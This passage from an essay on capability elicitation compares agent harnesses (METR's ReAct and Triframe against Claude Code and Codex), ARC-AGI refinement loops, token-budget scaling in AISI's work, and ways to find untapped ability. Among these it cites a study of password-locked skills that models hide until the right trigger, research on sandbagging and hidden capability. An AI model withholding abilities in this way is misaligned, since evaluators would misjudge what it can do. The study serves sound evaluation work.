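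Together with the Wharton tests of step-by-step prompts, these results suggest that the remaining benefit of an old technique depends on what it did for the old model. Asking for a habit the new model already has adds little, and developers have mostly absorbed techniques of this kind. Restrictions are riskier because they may take away freedom the new model needs. Similarly, DALL-E 3's users did better in Jahani and colleagues' experiment when GPT-4 left their prompts alone. Techniques that use more computation, such as voting, have lasted best.

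### METR's harness against Claude Code and Codex

Untapped ability is harder to study, and most of the recent evidence comes from changing the harness instead of the prompt. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one.

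Claude Code and Codex have had far more work put into them, and each developer has tuned its product for its own models, so one would expect them to do better. In *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critic argued that much of the progress programmers noticed during 2025 came from these two products, and that METR missed it by testing every model in a harness that was "almost certainly worse". A reply under the post on METR's behalf said that METR had tested both products.

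METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, METR used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates both time horizons for each. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to an even split. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe, METR's harness, but the difference is not statistically significant.

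METR also read some of the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a message to a user who wasn't there, such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited queries, it used most of them on a script that didn't print the results. These look like side effects of the products' strengths. Both are designed for a person to check in from time to time, and both prompt the model to keep to-do lists, which may be why Opus 4.5 didn't go back to a finished item.

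The comparison left out GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex. METR doubts that using it would more than double the horizon, but that still leaves room for quite a large gain. METR also thinks that its adapted versions of the two products could do moderately better with small changes, including a prompt not to give up early. OpenAI's guides stress this persistence reminder, so it would have been worth testing.

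So the critic was probably wrong that METR's choice of harness hid a large gain on METR's own tasks. The critic could still be right about everyday programming, where a person answers the model's questions and corrects its course. METR's test had no user, so it couldn't measure how much Claude Code helps in that setting.

### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

On other tasks, outsiders have found large gains by changing only the software around a model. ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". Its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and asks for the result of applying the same transformation to a new grid. A refinement loop works through each puzzle roughly like this:

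1. The model writes several candidate programs, or descriptions in words, for the hidden rule.
2. The harness applies each candidate to the example pairs and records where the output is wrong.
3. The model sees the errors and writes improved candidates.
4. The loop ends when a candidate reproduces every example, and the harness applies that candidate to the new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, calls this "a per-task iterative program optimization loop guided by a feedback signal". With feedback on each candidate, the loop can keep a single correct one out of hundreds, whereas a majority vote can only choose among answers the model already gives fairly often.

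Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and published it. ARC Prize verified that the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54%. It also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar improvement on Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. Both were among the newest reasoning models, already trained to reason step by step, yet an outside company still found a gap of at least 23 points.

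ARC Prize expected general improvements of this kind to "make their way 'behind the API'", meaning that developers would build them in and customers would stop noticing them. It also expected the best results on particular tasks to keep coming from outsiders, who have the specialist knowledge and can build the checks. The goal commands in Codex and Claude Code loosely fit the first expectation, though they derive much more directly from the Ralph loop than from anything ARC's contestants built.

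A later model that solves more ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by default hasn't necessarily absorbed the loop, because familiarity with the puzzles would also raise its score. During verification, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's usual pairing of numbers with colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

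### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra's headline scores in September 2026 were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one that uses OpenAI's context management. Those scores came from different reasoning settings, so the fairest comparison for the 99.9% run is the standard run at the same "high" setting, which scored 54.8% in ARC Prize's full results, 45.1 points lower. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $40,705 for that standard run.

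Astra's score in the standard harness depends on how well it writes notes. The harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, and Astra developed a shorthand for them, recording positions, rules and planned moves almost like algebra. OpenAI's harness also keeps the reasoning behind the notes. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, its runs in OpenAI's harness used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster, presumably because it didn't have to keep working out the same things.

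TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. (OpenAI's guide for programmers says that Astra doesn't offer that setting, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the discrepancy.) TNW also corrects a comparison that it and many other outlets had published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from OpenAI's harness and Sol's from the standard one. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, so it improved on Sol by about 55 points, not 92.

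The same confusion had arisen in July, when The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although OpenAI hadn't used the official harness. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but he thought using them was acceptable if developers clearly report the settings and the cost.

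Astra, like Sol, has almost no elicitation gap in Codex. Its gap with a generic harness is larger than Sol's was, though the two results come from different sets of games. OpenAI may have closed the gap for Codex users but widened it for others by training its models to rely on OpenAI's own settings.

Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark, so the main score has almost no room to show further gains. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch post, gives a finer measure, saying that Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Astra may still have untapped ability that these games can't show.

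Outsiders have continued to build their own harnesses for the games. *PRO-LONG* (2026) separates what is in the model's context from what the model can look up when needed, such as a log file. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then a combat solver, then a model of the guards' patrols, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize counts such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code to run. Letting the model write and run code also works with much weaker models. The team that won the first milestone prize of ARC Prize (2026) had a small open model play the games this way, using Python.

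### Why the harness results disagree

One careful comparison found that a specialised harness made no clear difference, and two others found gains of 23 and 45 points, but the three comparisons changed different things.

| Models and task | What changed | Score | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, software and research tasks | One capable harness replaced another | No significant difference | Same token limit for each model |
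| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | Repeated attempts, checked against examples | 31% to 54% | $0.81 to $31 per puzzle |
| GPT-6 Astra at high effort, ARC-AGI-3 | The model kept its earlier reasoning | 54.8% to 99.9% | $40,705 to $18,817 in total |

Poetiq's gain depended on the task. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with examples that any correct rule must reproduce, so a program can automatically reject rules that don't. A model rebuilding part of a large program often has no such check until somebody scores the result, which leaves a loop with much less feedback to use.

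For Astra, the length of the work mattered more. A short puzzle fits into one response, so a harness that discards the reasoning between requests does no harm. The games last hundreds of moves, and Astra had to recover its understanding of the rules from its notes with each new request. METR's tasks can also be long, but its harnesses appear to have kept whatever the models needed.

METR's results suggest that knowing a model best doesn't always give its developer a better harness, since Claude Code and Codex are both developers' own products and neither beat a general-purpose loop. OpenAI's harness helped Astra because the standard one didn't provide something that OpenAI had trained the model to use. If a generic harness leaves out nothing important, the developer's version has little to restore.

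Even the best known harness may still fall short of the model's limit. An engineer at Anthropic writes that better prompts and a better harness raised Claude's results on web design and long coding jobs "well above baseline", until both "hit ceilings". The engineer then tried a structure with several agents, inspired by a method in which one neural network generates images and another judges them. If this raised results further, as the engineer intended, the earlier methods had set the ceilings, not the model.

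### From one score to a curve

In 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put all such techniques on one scale. They sorted them into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (what is here called a harness), selection among several solutions, and the generation of training data. Because each technique had its own tests, they converted every gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. If C is the computation that went into the original model, and a model trained with C′ matches it without the technique, then

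compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose using ten times more training computation raises a model's score by 10 points. A technique that raises the score by 7 points then gives the same gain as using about five times more computation (10^0.7). Most of the techniques in the survey matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase, and some matched the gain from more than a twentyfold increase. Training a model to use one of them typically took less than 1% of the computation used in its original training.

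Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Their figures also describe the models of that time. A request for steps that improved a 2022 model as much as several times the computation would have may do nothing for one that reasons by default. Their warning about who can improve a model has held up best. Such techniques cost so little that many people who could never train a large model can use them, so a developer can't control how far others improve its model after release.

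The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make the search for such improvements more systematic. In its checklist, AISI asks researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures before drawing conclusions, and report techniques that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. It also asks them to consider whose abilities an experiment is meant to represent, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group will get different results from the same model.

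Evaluators have to read what the models did to find the glaring failures. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among the 6,390 transcripts examined. A model that refuses a task, or whose command fails because the harness passed it on incorrectly, gets the same zero as a model that can't do the task. METR found a fault of this kind in its own comparison, where the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

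AISI's more recent work concerns how many tokens a model may use in a test. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI, working with the security firm Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, extends this to software, maths and other fields. It argues that evaluators should report a curve of scores at different budgets instead of one score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

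About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that a task that would take a person ten times longer requires about five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1), so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

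By contrast, when METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, the time horizon barely changed. But METR started from 8 million tokens, already more than three times AISI's lower budget, and used an older model, different tasks and a 50% success rate. The curve may have flattened before METR's starting point. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with Poetiq's puzzles. Drawing on the same distinction, METR (2026) has since concluded that a single figure is enough where spending hardly affects the score, but that the measurement has to account for spending where it keeps raising the score.

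AISI's most important result for absorption is that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones. One recent model's cyber horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps the budget fixed from year to year will therefore tend to miss more of each new model's ability, even as the developer trains more useful habits into it. Newer models do better on average, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

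### Techniques that nobody has found yet

With all these methods, an evaluator can measure a gap only against techniques that someone has already thought of. Someone testing GPT-3 in June 2020, for instance, would probably not have tried step-by-step prompting. If a careful search finds no gap, there may be none, or the searchers may not have thought of the technique that would reveal it.

One reply is to test elicitation methods on models with a known skill hidden behind a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*. This shows which methods can work and how often they miss a skill that is there. The success rate may not carry over to other cases, because a skill that an experimenter has hidden may be easier or harder to recover than one that nobody has learned to ask for.

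Another reply is that repeated attempts can partly replace skilful prompting. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average because it rarely starts in a useful way. A single test will almost certainly record a failure, but 200 tests have a 63% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A success shows the evaluator that the ability exists before anyone has found a prompt that elicits it reliably. This could have revealed GPT-3's arithmetic ability if some of its answers had included the working. The method only works when success is easy to recognise and hard to reach by luck, as with a proof or a working exploit but not a four-way multiple-choice question.

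A curve that levels off is weaker evidence of a model's limit than it looks, because it describes only one harness. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, moving Astra from high to maximum effort added 7.9 points. An evaluator who knew only that harness might reasonably have guessed that the model was approaching its limit in the sixties, even though it could score over 98%.

Evaluators can also answer that they only need to know what people will plausibly get out of a model while it is in use, not S*, and that they can test again when a new technique appears. Open contests help find such techniques early. ARC Prize's 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, far more attempts than any institute could make alone. This answer works well for puzzles and programming but less well for dangerous abilities. Nobody can responsibly hold a public contest to get the most out of a model at designing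 a pathogen, and testing again comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights.

For those cases, a safety margin is more realistic. If earlier techniques often improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation, a developer could treat a model as dangerous once a similar improvement would bring it to the threshold. This assumes that the next technique will resemble earlier ones, which may be wrong, but it is better than leaving no margin for new techniques.

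AISI suggests that elicitation can also be used for forecasting, because later models may do by default what a current model can do only with elaborate help. In the case of Medprompt, an evaluator who saw GPT-4 reach 90% on MedQA with every available technique in 2023 could have predicted that a later model would soon reach 90% when given only the question. That prediction would have been too cautious, since o1-preview reached 96%. It also would not have shown what o1-preview could do with techniques suited to it.
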